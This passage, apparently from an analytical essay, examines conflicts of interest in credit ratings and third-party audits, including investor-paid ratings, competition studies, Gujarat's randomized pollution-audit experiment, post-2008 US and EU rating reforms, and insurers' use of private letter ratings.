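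Issuers still hired and paid S&P, but they lost some control over which opinions investors could see. If S&P kept a struggling company at BBB while Egan-Jones cut it to BB, subscribers would notice the disagreement and could later check who had been right. In the earlier inequality, where inflating a grade is profitable if F > d × R, a second opinion raises d, the chance of exposure. An agency that gains $1 million from an inflated grade (F) and has $20 million of future profit at risk (R) does better to be honest once d passes 5 percent. A second opinion that raises d from 3 to 6 percent would therefore make honesty more profitable for the agency without any change in its fee.

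S&P may also have improved because companies became more candid. According to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news after Egan-Jones began covering their companies, and companies reversed earlier accounting choices that had made their earnings look better. Coverage by S&P had no such effect on disclosure. The added disclosure would have given S&P better information, even if it never worried about embarrassment. Alternatively, Egan-Jones may have added companies just as investors became nervous about them, when S&P might have been watching those companies more closely anyway.

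According to Bae, Driss and Roberts, Strobl and Xia compared S&P's ratings from 1999 to 2009 with those of Egan-Jones. They looked for companies that S&P had most reason to please. Some had a lot of short-term debt and so would probably need new ratings soon. Others had spread their past business among several agencies, or had recently appointed a chief executive or finance chief who might switch agencies. S&P rated all of these companies more generously, by about one-fifth of a notch on average.

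Strobl and Xia found no sign that investors allowed for the generosity of issuer-paid ratings. But Badoer, Demiroglu and James found in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that investors demanded more interest when an issuer-paid rating was higher than the investor-paid one.

Other evidence suggests that agencies did not give big corporate clients special protection. Covitz and Harrison, also cited in the review, examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002 and found that markets anticipated the downgrades of large issuers less than those of small ones. If the agencies had delayed downgrades for their largest clients, investors should have seen them coming, and the bonds' prices should have fallen well in advance. Bonsall, describing later research for Penn State, likewise said that agencies act responsibly because they have a reputation to maintain.

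Egan-Jones is not neutral either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Subscribers bound by rating rules can want lenient ratings as much as issuers do. Research summarized in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) also concludes that investors' preferences are likely to bias investor-paid ratings, though scrutiny from the company's investors can counteract this.

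*Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) is the most direct comparison of the two payment models. It compares the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and finds that neither model consistently produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

The case for replacing one payer with another is therefore weak. The evidence is better for adding a second evaluator who answers to different people, but that evaluator needs enough information to form its own view. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, point out that agencies can rate corporate bonds from public accounts, whereas an issuer of structured products can prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the data. Any evaluated party that controls its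 evaluator's access to information can do the same.

### A new competitor for the same clients

Becker and Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch, which, unlike Egan-Jones, competed for the same customers as Moody's and S&P. Fitch merged with a rival in 1997 and bought two more in 2000. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in airlines, shipping, trucking and pipelines.

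Becker and Milbourn found that the quality of Moody's and S&P's ratings fell where competition from Fitch was growing most. The two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became a poorer guide to bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default, including at the line between investment grade and junk, which many rules rely on. In one version of the calculation, companies rated junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

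The effect on ratings was smaller. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-notch higher rating for about one company in five. With stricter controls, the figure was one company in nine, and for individual bonds it was one in 17.

Rating shopping is an unlikely explanation. Moody's and S&P rated almost all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, even if the issuer refused to pay, so an issuer could not suppress a harsh rating. Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the two agencies' concern for their reputations. With Fitch taking some of their future business, they had less to lose by being lenient, which means a lower R in the inequality.

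Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else might have caused both its growth and the higher ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth in an industry and that industry's borrowing or profits. Company accounts predicted default just as well as before, which suggests that the companies had not become harder to judge.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, thought that unobserved features of each industry affected both Fitch's share and the ratings. When they controlled for these features, the link between Fitch's share and ratings disappeared. This casts real doubt on whether Fitch's growth inflated corporate ratings at all. It does not refute the finding that ratings became worse at predicting default, since that could happen without ratings rising on average.

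Results from other markets are mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* reports that Moody's and S&P gave governments' bonds higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after Dominion Bond Rating Service did, even though Dominion itself seemed lenient. Among Canadian companies, Dominion appears to have raised its own ratings under pressure from its three larger rivals, according to Bae, Driss and Roberts.

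Adding evaluators alone is therefore not a reliable remedy. Fitch could take S&P's clients, so S&P had a reason to please them. Egan-Jones sold to investors, so it threatened S&P mainly because it could show that S&P was wrong. This difference in how a competitor threatens the incumbent is probably the most useful distinction for other kinds of evaluation, although it rests partly on the disputed Fitch result.

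The speed of feedback may also matter. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with stock analysts. Other researchers have found that competition among analysts helps. Investors indirectly pay analysts, whose forecasts are short-term, while a bond may have 20 years to run when an agency first rates it.

### Assigning auditors at random in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, one of India's fastest-growing industrial states. The experimental design avoided the problem of hidden causes.

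Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. In the part of the system that Duflo and colleagues studied, the plant hired and paid a private firm, whose staff visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke. The system had safeguards: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

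In practice, a plant could choose an auditor known to be lenient and agree on the result beforehand. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the required measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

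- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

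Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants that were still under the old rules, so Duflo and colleagues could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Auditors' reports | Re-measurements |
|---|---|---|
| All readings within the legal limit, old rules | about 85% | 56% |
| All readings within the legal limit, new rules | about 67% | about 62% |
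| Smoke-particle readings just under the limit, old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Smoke-particle readings just under the limit, new rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. The new rules reduced this by about 80 percent. Auditors seem to have cheated by choosing readings a little below the limit. For smoke particles, they put nearly three-quarters of their readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean, although real readings were widely scattered. The new rules made this much less common but did not end it.

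Some audit firms (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second) worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The new rules therefore changed what the same firms did, rather than merely attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the other group account for some of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reductions came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

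This pattern fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 50 percent over the limit, but in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, so accurate reports were a serious threat only to plants far over the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but those figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

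The four parts were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. With only a higher fee, auditors could pocket the extra money. With only re-measurement, lenient auditors would still attract clients. And if the regulator assigned auditors but left the price at 24,000 rupees, the auditors could not afford to do the work.

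Two findings give some evidence about the separate effects, though neither comes from random variation. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-measured also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realized that someone might check those readings too.

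The method should carry over best to evaluations that someone else can cheaply repeat. A second inspector can check a pollution reading within weeks, but nobody can check a bond rating that quickly. Running a fixed set of test questions on an AI system is like auditing pollution, but estimating the chance of a rare disaster is more like rating a bond, so paying an evaluator for accuracy would be much harder there.

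Gujarat also had a regulator that could impose the new rules and punish the worst plants. Without one, accurate reports might have changed nothing. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that over a longer period the people doing the re-measuring might start colluding with the auditors.

Random assignment also costs more when an evaluator needs a long time to understand a client. For financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. But long relationships can lead to inflated grades. Mählmann, cited by Bae, Driss and Roberts, found that companies that had been with a rating agency for 11 years had grades about 0.6 notches higher than similar companies in their first year, a difference their default rates did not justify.

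### Bias without lying

An auditor who writes down a reading without taking it knows that it is false, but Max Bazerman, Don Moore and George Loewenstein had argued that bias in auditing is often unintentional. As Duflo and colleagues summarize the argument, auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests.

In laboratory experiments, Moore, Bazerman and colleagues had people who were paid by one side give both public and private judgments. The private judgments also leaned toward the side that paid, even when people had a reason to be accurate. If they had only been lying, their private judgments would have been accurate, so they seem to have believed their own biased conclusions.

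A rating leaves plenty of room for this kind of bias. In the earlier stress test, a 40 percent default rate and a 50 percent loss on each default required 20 percent subordination. Suppose an analyst who wants the deal to work settles on 38 percent and 47.5 percent instead. Each figure is only a twentieth lower and easy to defend, but the requirement falls to 18 percent. The analyst can do this without deciding to favor the client. If much of the bias was of this kind, it is easier to understand why Hill thinks the agencies convinced themselves and why Fons thought highly of his colleagues' morals.

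Such bias is hard to deter. Penalties for dishonesty can discourage an agency from knowingly inflating a grade, but they may do little to sway an analyst who sincerely believes that 18 percent is enough. Having someone else assign and pay the evaluator looks more promising, because it weakens the attachment that causes the bias.

Gujarat is only a partial test of that idea. Its auditors changed their reports when their incentives changed, so their ties to clients could be overcome. But they were reading instruments, which left little room for sincere disagreement. The same reform might do less for an evaluator who must weigh ambiguous evidence.

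The laboratory results are weak evidence of how large the bias would be among professionals. Rating analysts have training and colleagues who can object, but they also have clients they have known for years and far more money at stake. The experiments do show that an honest evaluator can still be biased. Investigators who search an agency's emails for deliberate favoritism might find none even if the client's money had influenced the ratings.

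## Rules adopted after 2008 and their measured effects

After 2008, lawmakers in the United States and Europe changed what agencies and arrangers must disclose, how agencies organize their staff, when investors can sue them, and how far regulators rely on their grades. They nearly always left issuers free to choose and pay their agencies. In the main US law, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, Congress combined parts of two approaches, which Coffee (2011), in *Ratings Reform*, traces to a split among the agencies' critics. One camp blamed conflicts of interest and wanted to make agencies easier to sue or to limit the issuer's choice of agency. The other blamed the rules that gave high grades regulatory force and wanted to repeal them.

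### Opening the deal data to rivals

Since June 2010, an amendment to the SEC's Rule 17g-5 has required the arranger of a structured deal to post everything it gives the hired agency on a password-protected website at the same time. The hired agency keeps a list of the deals it is working on, and any other NRSRO can log in, study the data and publish its own rating. To discourage agencies from viewing data without issuing ratings, the rule requires an agency that looks at data on ten or more securities in a year to rate at least a tenth of them.

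The SEC first proposed wider access, so that academics as well as rating agencies could analyze a deal while the hired agency was still rating it, but the final rule limits access to nationally recognized statistical rating organizations (NRSROs).

Agencies have rarely used this access to publish full unsolicited ratings, because an agency that does so earns nothing from the deal and may annoy a bank that could hire it for the next one. The rule removed the arranger's control over information but gave nobody a reason to pay for unsolicited ratings.

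The rule meant to help agencies that weren't hired rate a deal may have encouraged them to publish commentary instead, which takes less work than a full rating. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies* describes the SEC's finding in 2013 that some agencies were publishing unsolicited commentary on their rivals' ratings. Such commentary can warn investors about a lenient rating, but it may also come from an agency that resents losing the deal. In 2024 the SEC still defended the rule, arguing that without it an agency that wasn't hired might find it difficult or impossible to rate a deal. But the possibility of an unsolicited rating does little to deter leniency if rivals almost never publish one.

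### Separating analysts from sales

The conduct rules address the kind of behavior investigators found at S&P and Moody's. In August 2014 the SEC barred agencies from issuing a rating if anyone who helps determine it, or helps develop or approve the method behind it, also takes part in sales or is influenced by sales considerations. The ban covers decisions like S&P's delay of its new CDO model and Moody's looser Aaa limit. Small agencies can apply for an exemption.

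The same rules cover analysts who leave to work for a company they rated. The agency must conduct a "look-back" review of whether the prospect of the job influenced the rating. If it did, the agency must promptly decide whether to revise the rating, and must publish the result and disclose the conflict. This addresses an individual analyst's conflict of interest, which is a smaller problem than the agency's incentive to keep a client.

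An older SEC rule bars an agency from rating a client that supplied 10 percent or more of its revenue in the previous year. That limit would have done little before the crisis. Coffee reports that Lehman Brothers, the largest underwriter of mortgage securities in 2007, had 10.8 percent of the market. If an agency had rated every deal in that market and earned half its revenue from them, Lehman would have accounted for only about 5 percent of its revenue. Yet the top six underwriters controlled more than half the market, and any of them could have hurt the agency by leaving. The limit is more likely to affect new agencies with few clients, and the SEC gave one of them, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a temporary exemption.

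SEC staff now examine every NRSRO each year. According to Carrier Management (2013), their 2013 report found that four smaller agencies had failed to separate analysis from business, and that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods. Similar problems have continued. SEC staff (2025) describe a senior employee at a small agency who took part in both sales and rating decisions. The agency denied that the employee had tried to influence the ratings, but issued a warning letter and tightened its controls. Another small agency had evaluated its analysts in a way that rewarded speed without regard to quality, and dropped the system after SEC staff objected.

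Conflicts of interest made up 11.5 percent of the SEC staff's findings from 2016 to 2021, and failures to follow internal policies and methods made up 30.6 percent, according to HousingWire's *Nation's credit rating agencies are put under the SEC's microscope*. These are shares of the violations examiners noticed, so they are weak evidence of how often commercial pressure changed a rating.

US law also forbids the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods agencies use. The SEC can punish an agency for departing from its published method but can't require a stricter one, so an agency that openly adopts a lenient method and applies it consistently may be complying with the rules.

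Corrections can be slow even within these limits. In 2022, SEC staff found that a small agency did not appear to gather and analyze all the material facts when rating an issuer. The agency still hadn't fixed this two annual examinations later. In September 2024, the SEC brought settled cases against six agencies, including the big three, for failing to keep electronic messages about ratings. Investigators of the pre-crisis ratings had relied heavily on such messages.

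### Publishing the track record

Agencies must now publish standardized statistics showing how often bonds they placed in each grade defaulted or were upgraded or downgraded. They must also publish the histories of individual ratings, after a delay, so outsiders can do their own calculations. Coffee thought competition would help only if agencies competed on accuracy, and that this required making their relative performance "transparently and painfully clear".

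Disclosure is most useful for low grades, where defaults are common, and reveals much less about high ones. Suppose two agencies have each rated 500 bonds AAA, and the default rate is one in 1,000 for one agency's bonds and two in 1,000 for the other's. If defaults are independent, there is a 53 percent chance that the worse agency has had no more defaults than the better one.

The data can be incomplete too. According to the SEC's 2025 report, for two consecutive months one small agency left many ratings out of the histories it posted. The performance tables also omit ratings that an arranger sought informally but never bought.

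### A liability rule that the market stopped

US securities law makes an expert whose opinion appears in a bond's registration statement liable if the opinion is misleading, unless the expert investigated with reasonable care. The SEC had exempted NRSROs from this liability. Dodd-Frank ended the exemption in July 2010, and the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include their ratings in registration statements. SEC rules required registered asset-backed deals to disclose the ratings on which the sale depended, so those deals could not go ahead without the agencies' consent.

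Within days of the repeal, the SEC's staff told Ford's financing arm that they would not recommend action against it for leaving ratings out of its prospectuses. In November they extended this relief indefinitely. The repeal remained law, but the new liability did not reach the market where it mattered most. The agencies could refuse to let issuers use their ratings in prospectuses because issuers and investors needed ratings more urgently than the agencies needed any particular deal.

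Another change, still in force, lets investors suing a rating agency for fraud rely on evidence that it knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts behind a rating or to have someone else verify them. They must still show more than an incorrect rating.

### Removing ratings from the rulebooks

Dodd-Frank also required federal regulators to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other standards, and they largely did. Bank regulators began removing ratings from their rules in 2012, and at the end of 2013 the SEC dropped them from the net capital rule, where the NRSRO designation had begun. A broker can now decide for itself whether a bond's risk is low enough to qualify for the smaller haircut. The requirement did not cover state insurance regulators, who kept using ratings.

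Private rules still create much of the old demand for ratings. According to the SEC's 2025 report, investment guidelines for pension plans and bond funds commonly require ratings from particular agencies, and many have historically named Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Some bond indexes admit only securities rated by specified agencies. Index funds buy what is in the index, and their share of the assets in long-term US funds grew from 21 percent at the end of 2011 to 43 percent at the end of 2021. A bond without a rating from the specified agencies can lose these buyers even though no regulator requires one.

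Coffee had predicted that reliance on ratings would not fall much. He thought most institutions could not analyze opaque bonds themselves, and that many wanted inflated grades so they could hold risky bonds with high yields. Removing the government's license does not remove either reason for relying on ratings. S&P's ratings business still earned $3.3 billion in 2023, although that figure also depends on how many bonds companies issue.

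### Europe's limits on choice

The European Union went further than the United States in restricting the issuer's choice, but with little practical effect. Its 2013 rules limit an issuer to four years with the same agency when it sells re-securitizations, which are bonds built from other securitized bonds, such as CDOs of RMBS. The agency then cannot take a new contract for these ratings from that issuer for as long as the old one lasted, up to four years. The European Commission had proposed requiring most issuers to rotate agencies.

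The EU has banned most new re-securitizations since 2019, so the rotation rule has almost nothing left to apply to. Even without the ban, the rule would not have ended shopping, because the issuer still chooses the replacement agency. It does weaken one motive for catering, since an agency that must leave after four years has less future business to protect.

A broader rule requires an issuer that wants a rating on any structured bond to hire at least two agencies. This was already customary for US mortgage deals before the crisis, and the rule doesn't stop an issuer from consulting three agencies and dropping the strictest. When Bolton and colleagues argue for compulsory ratings from both agencies, they assume that only two exist, so the issuer can't drop either.

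According to the *CRA Market Share Report* (2024) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, issuers planning to hire two or more agencies must also consider one with no more than 10 percent of the EU market. Issuers that decide against it need only record the decision, for which there is a voluntary form. National regulators enforce the rule. The 2023 edition of the report put Fitch's market share at 10.26 percent. If that share had fallen to 10 percent, issuers could have satisfied the rule by hiring Fitch, the world's third-largest agency, even though the rule is meant to help small agencies.

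### The board that would have assigned the rater

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a much stronger measure, proposed by Al Franken, a Democrat from Minnesota, and Roger Wicker, a Republican from Mississippi. A board overseen by the SEC, with a majority of investor representatives, would choose the agency that gave each structured deal its first rating. The board could use a lottery, a rotation or another method, and could send more work to agencies with better records. The issuer would pay a reasonable fee but could not pick the agency, though it could still buy further ratings from anyone.

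Under the proposal, the issuer would still pay for the first rating but would not choose the agency. In the earlier example of three honest agencies, the arranger hired the one that required 18 percent subordination. A lottery would give investors a rating that required 19 percent on average, and they would know that nobody had chosen it for its leniency. The issuer could still buy a second rating from the agency that required 18 percent, but investors could compare the two.

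Catering is harder to remove. An agency assigned by lottery doesn't need to please the arranger to keep that assignment, but it might still be lenient in the hope of being hired for the optional second ratings on later deals. How much the plan reduced catering would depend on how much agencies could earn from those second ratings.

House and Senate negotiators replaced the board with a study. They directed the SEC to create an assignment system after the study if it judged one necessary or appropriate, using the Franken-Wicker design unless it found a better alternative. The SEC's *Comments on Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study* lists meetings its staff held with Franken, Moody's, Fitch, KBRA and Morningstar while preparing the study.

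The study, published in December 2012, examined an assignment system, changes to the Rule 17g-5 program, and other ways of paying agencies. According to the law firm Orrick, the study recommended a roundtable to discuss these options. The Center for Financial Stability's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* notes that the study made no definitive recommendation. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 but did not go on to propose an assignment rule.

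The most practical of opponents' three main objections concerned quality. An agency with a guaranteed share of the work has less reason to invest in better analysis, and a lottery might give a complicated deal to an agency with little experience of it. The board could require experience and reward accuracy, but the AAA example above shows that it might take a long time to tell a good agency from a bad one. Gujarat's assigned auditors were checked by repeat measurements within weeks, but a bond rater can't be checked that way.

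Another worry was that an arranger assigned a strict agency might withdraw the deal, alter it slightly and resubmit it, hoping to be assigned a more lenient one. The board could respond by assigning the same agency to any similar deal, but it would then have to decide which deals were similar. Agencies might also adjust their ratings to suit whatever formula the board used to judge them.

Finally, investors might think the government endorses a rating if an official board chose the agency. That would work against the same law's effort to make investors rely less on ratings. The objection has some force, but investors can already make the same mistake about NRSRO registration, and the SEC has to warn that it is not a "seal of approval".

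These objections do not show that assignment would have been worse than letting the arranger choose, but they made an unfamiliar system look risky to a regulator that was free not to adopt it. Ivey (2020) reported in *Issuer-Pays Ratings Model a Problem with No Solution* that the SEC was again under pressure over ratings shopping in mortgage and asset-backed bonds, and that the big agencies were reluctant to give up issuer fees.

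### Did ratings improve?

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that corporate ratings became stricter after the law passed, but not more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning junk ratings for companies that did not default within a year. Bond prices also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that the downgrades gave investors less information.

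A penalty for excessive optimism can easily have this effect. An agency that fears a lawsuit or scandal over a default can protect itself by giving doubtful companies lower ratings, even when its own analysis supports higher ones. Dimitrov and colleagues found stronger effects in industries where Fitch had a small market share. They interpret this as a sign that Moody's and S&P were protecting their reputations, since they had more future business to lose where they faced less competition.

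The economy was recovering during this period, and when fewer companies default, more junk ratings turn out to be false warnings even if rating standards stay the same. Dimitrov and colleagues controlled for the business cycle and still found the change. A bigger limitation is that they studied corporate bonds, while the worst failures had been in structured finance. Their result gives good reason for caution about liability and public pressure as remedies, but it can't show whether the law improved mortgage ratings.

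The evidence from structured finance after the crisis is less reassuring. Much of it comes from one episode at S&P involving commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), which are bonds paid from loans on offices, shops, hotels and other business property. When rating them, an agency compares each property's income with its loan payments. Suppose a building earns $1.2 million a year and its actual payments are $650,000, but the agency's stress test assumes $850,000. The income covers the stressed payments 1.41 times. If the agency instead uses the average of the two payments, $750,000, the ratio rises to 1.6, the loan looks safer, and the deal needs less subordination.

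The SEC found that in 2011 S&P rated six deals, and issued preliminary ratings on two more, using a looser method than the one it had publicly described. That July, S&P suddenly withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion deal that Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were about to complete. Banks arranging deals of this type then largely stopped hiring S&P to rate them.

S&P published new criteria in 2012 and tried to return to the market. In *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, Baghai and Becker (2020) found that it then eased its standards relative to other agencies and won back some of the lost business. S&P had lost customers because its reputation was damaged, but those customers were arrangers, and it could attract them again with more generous ratings. The evidence covers only one agency in one market, and S&P may have had sound reasons for some of its changes. However, the easing was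 measured relative to other agencies, which rules out a general improvement in property markets as the explanation.

In January 2015 S&P agreed to pay more than $58 million to the SEC and $19 million to New York and Massachusetts. It also agreed not to rate the main type of multi-borrower CMBS deal for a year. One of the SEC's charges was that S&P had promoted its 2012 criteria with a misleading article about how well its AAA bonds would survive conditions like those of the Great Depression. S&P settled that charge without admitting or denying it. Under the post-crisis rules, the SEC could act because S&P had misdescribed its method, and the one-year ban took away the business that S&P's leniency was meant to win. The SEC would have had a much weaker case if S&P had openly announced the looser calculation.

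New agencies did not solve the problem either. In *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (2018), Flynn and Ghent studied their entry into structured finance after the crisis, when the older agencies' reputations were very poor. The entrants gave higher ratings than the incumbents, particularly on interest-only tranches. As the entrants' share of a type of security grew, the incumbents began giving higher ratings too. This agrees with Becker and Milbourn's account of Fitch's growth, and it comes from a market where arrangers really could drop a strict agency.

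A higher rating may be accurate rather than inflated, and it can take ten years to learn whether a commercial mortgage was sound. Many of the loans made in 2013 and 2014 require the borrower to repay or refinance a large balance at the end of the term. According to the SEC's 2025 report, these loans are coming due while interest rates are higher and many offices are emptier, so the ratings from that period will face a harder test than they did in the years just after they were issued.

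### Who pays now, and who has the business

Issuer-pays is still the primary model among the ten US-registered agencies, according to the SEC's 2025 report. In Britain, FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* classes eight of the nine registered agencies as issuer-pays. The exception, the Economist Intelligence Unit, had 1.90 percent of the market. (The FCA is Britain's financial regulator.)

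The big three remain dominant by most measures:

| Combined share of S&P, Moody's and Fitch | Earlier | More recent |
|---|---|---|
| All outstanding ratings by US-registered agencies | 98.8% (2007) | 94.2% (end of 2023) |
| Outstanding ratings of asset-backed securities | 91% (2012 report) | 67% (end of 2023) |
| Revenue of US-registered agencies | 94.1% (2020) | 91.9% (2023) |
| Revenue in the EU | roughly 88% (2012) | 90.3% (2023) |
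| Revenue in the UK | 92.1% (2021) | 91.6% (2024) |

The 2012 figure for asset-backed securities comes from Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012), and the EU figure for that year comes from Keogh. The two EU figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one includes Britain. They provide no evidence that the duty to consider a small agency has made the market less concentrated.

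The big three's share of US ratings varies widely by type of bond. Government securities account for 77 percent of all outstanding ratings, and the big three issue nearly all of those. Excluding government securities, their share falls to 79 percent. Their share of ratings on asset-backed securities has dropped, but by less than the figures show, because DBRS, a Canadian-founded agency now owned by Morningstar, moved many of its existing ratings into that category in 2023.

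Figures for new deals avoid this problem, and they show a large change in the market at the center of the 2008 crisis. In the first half of 2024, Fitch rated 63 percent of new US mortgage-backed securities by value, DBRS 46 percent and KBRA 42 percent, while S&P rated 15 percent and Moody's 13 percent. (The shares add up to more than 100 percent because most deals have several ratings.) Arrangers therefore have more agencies to choose from than they did in 2006. In the shopping models, this helps investors only if they can see which agencies the arranger turned down.

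Regulators still control entry to some of these markets. In August 2026 the SEC declined to register Egan-Jones to rate asset-backed and government securities (Egan-Jones, 2026). The firm said that clients had asked it to apply and that it expected to resolve the SEC's concerns. The British rules are due for review.

Investors increasingly order ratings themselves, according to the SEC's 2025 report, often on the understanding that the agency will not publish them. This is the biggest recent change in who pays, and it came without any reform of issuer-pays. An investor who needs a high grade to satisfy a capital rule has much the same reason to shop for ratings as an arranger, and outsiders cannot check the result. In April 2026 ESMA opened its own inquiry, the *Call for Evidence on the restricted subscription and private credit ratings*.

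## Private ratings of life insurers' investments

A life insurer may collect premiums for decades before it pays a claim. US regulators require it to hold capital in case its investments lose money in the meantime, and they judge the risk of most of its bonds by their credit ratings. By the end of 2025, US life insurers held about $480 billion of bonds with private letter ratings, which agencies disclose to selected parties but not to the market. An insurer can order such a rating itself, and a high rating reduces the capital it must hold.

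### What a notch is worth to an insurer

State regulators oversee American insurers and coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The rules give each bond a capital charge, a percentage of the bond's carrying value. For most bonds, an agency's rating automatically determines the charge. SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) puts the share at roughly 80 percent of US insurers' fixed-income securities. An agency only has to be an NRSRO and apply for its ratings to count. NAIC's *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (2026) describes this arrangement as relying on agencies "with no oversight".

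Until 2021 the NAIC sorted bonds into six broad categories, so an A-minus bond had the same charge as an AAA one. It then switched to 20 categories that match the agencies' notches. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, give the old and new charges, which work out as follows for a $100 million bond, before an adjustment for diversification:

| Rating | Capital required before the change | Capital required after |
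|---|---|---|
| BB-plus | $4.46 million | $3.15 million |
| BB-minus | $4.46 million | $6.02 million |

Regrading a bond from BB-minus to BB-plus saved an insurer no capital under the old rules, but under the new ones it reduces the required capital by $2.87 million, or about $1.43 million per notch. If tying up capital costs the insurer's owners 8 percent a year, each notch is worth about $115,000 a year on this bond. A BBB rating would lower the requirement further, to about $1.5 million, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*.

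The NAIC wanted capital charges to follow risk more closely, and the finer scale would achieve this if ratings were accurate. But it also gave insurers a reason to want ratings that were even one notch higher.

### Who orders a private rating

Accounts differ on who pays for private letter ratings. Drexler and Polacek, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, write that these ratings are disclosed only to the investor who pays for them. Institutional Investor reports that they go to the issuer and a limited set of investors, usually under confidentiality restrictions. KBRA, one of the main providers, says it sends each private rating to "the engaging entity", which could be the issuer or an investor. KBRA's general disclosure lists issuers, underwriters, and firms that insure or guarantee debt as the payers for its ratings. It does not list investors who order a rating on a bond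 they are buying, though standard wording like this may not cover every arrangement.

Issuers probably pay for some private ratings and investors for others. The SEC has reported that investors increasingly order ratings themselves, but Drexler and Polacek's data come from insurers' filings on what they own, which can't show who paid for each rating.

The answer matters less here than it usually would, because the borrower and the insurer both want a high grade. They can also have the same owner. Investment firms such as Apollo and KKR have bought or built life insurers, and privately rated securities can exceed 20 percent of those insurers' rated credit portfolios. Drexler and Polacek found that large insurers owned by private equity held about 4 percentage points more of their assets in privately rated securities than other large insurers did, after allowing for other differences.

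Insurers do not always report such ties correctly. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026), insurers controlled by Mark Walter, the chief executive of Guggenheim Partners, disclosed that they had failed to label more than $20 billion of loans as affiliated. Federal prosecutors are investigating.

Most of the private ratings that life insurers use come from Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS. The big three agencies rated roughly 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialized firms rose from about 2,000 to 7,000, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited by Institutional Investor. Egan-Jones's investor-paid ratings seemed to make S&P more careful about corporate bonds, but private ratings put little such pressure on other agencies because hardly anyone sees them.

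### How insurers responded to the new charges

Insurers say they use private ratings to keep sensitive information confidential, but critics suspect they do it to get higher ratings. Drexler and Polacek used the capital reform to compare these explanations.

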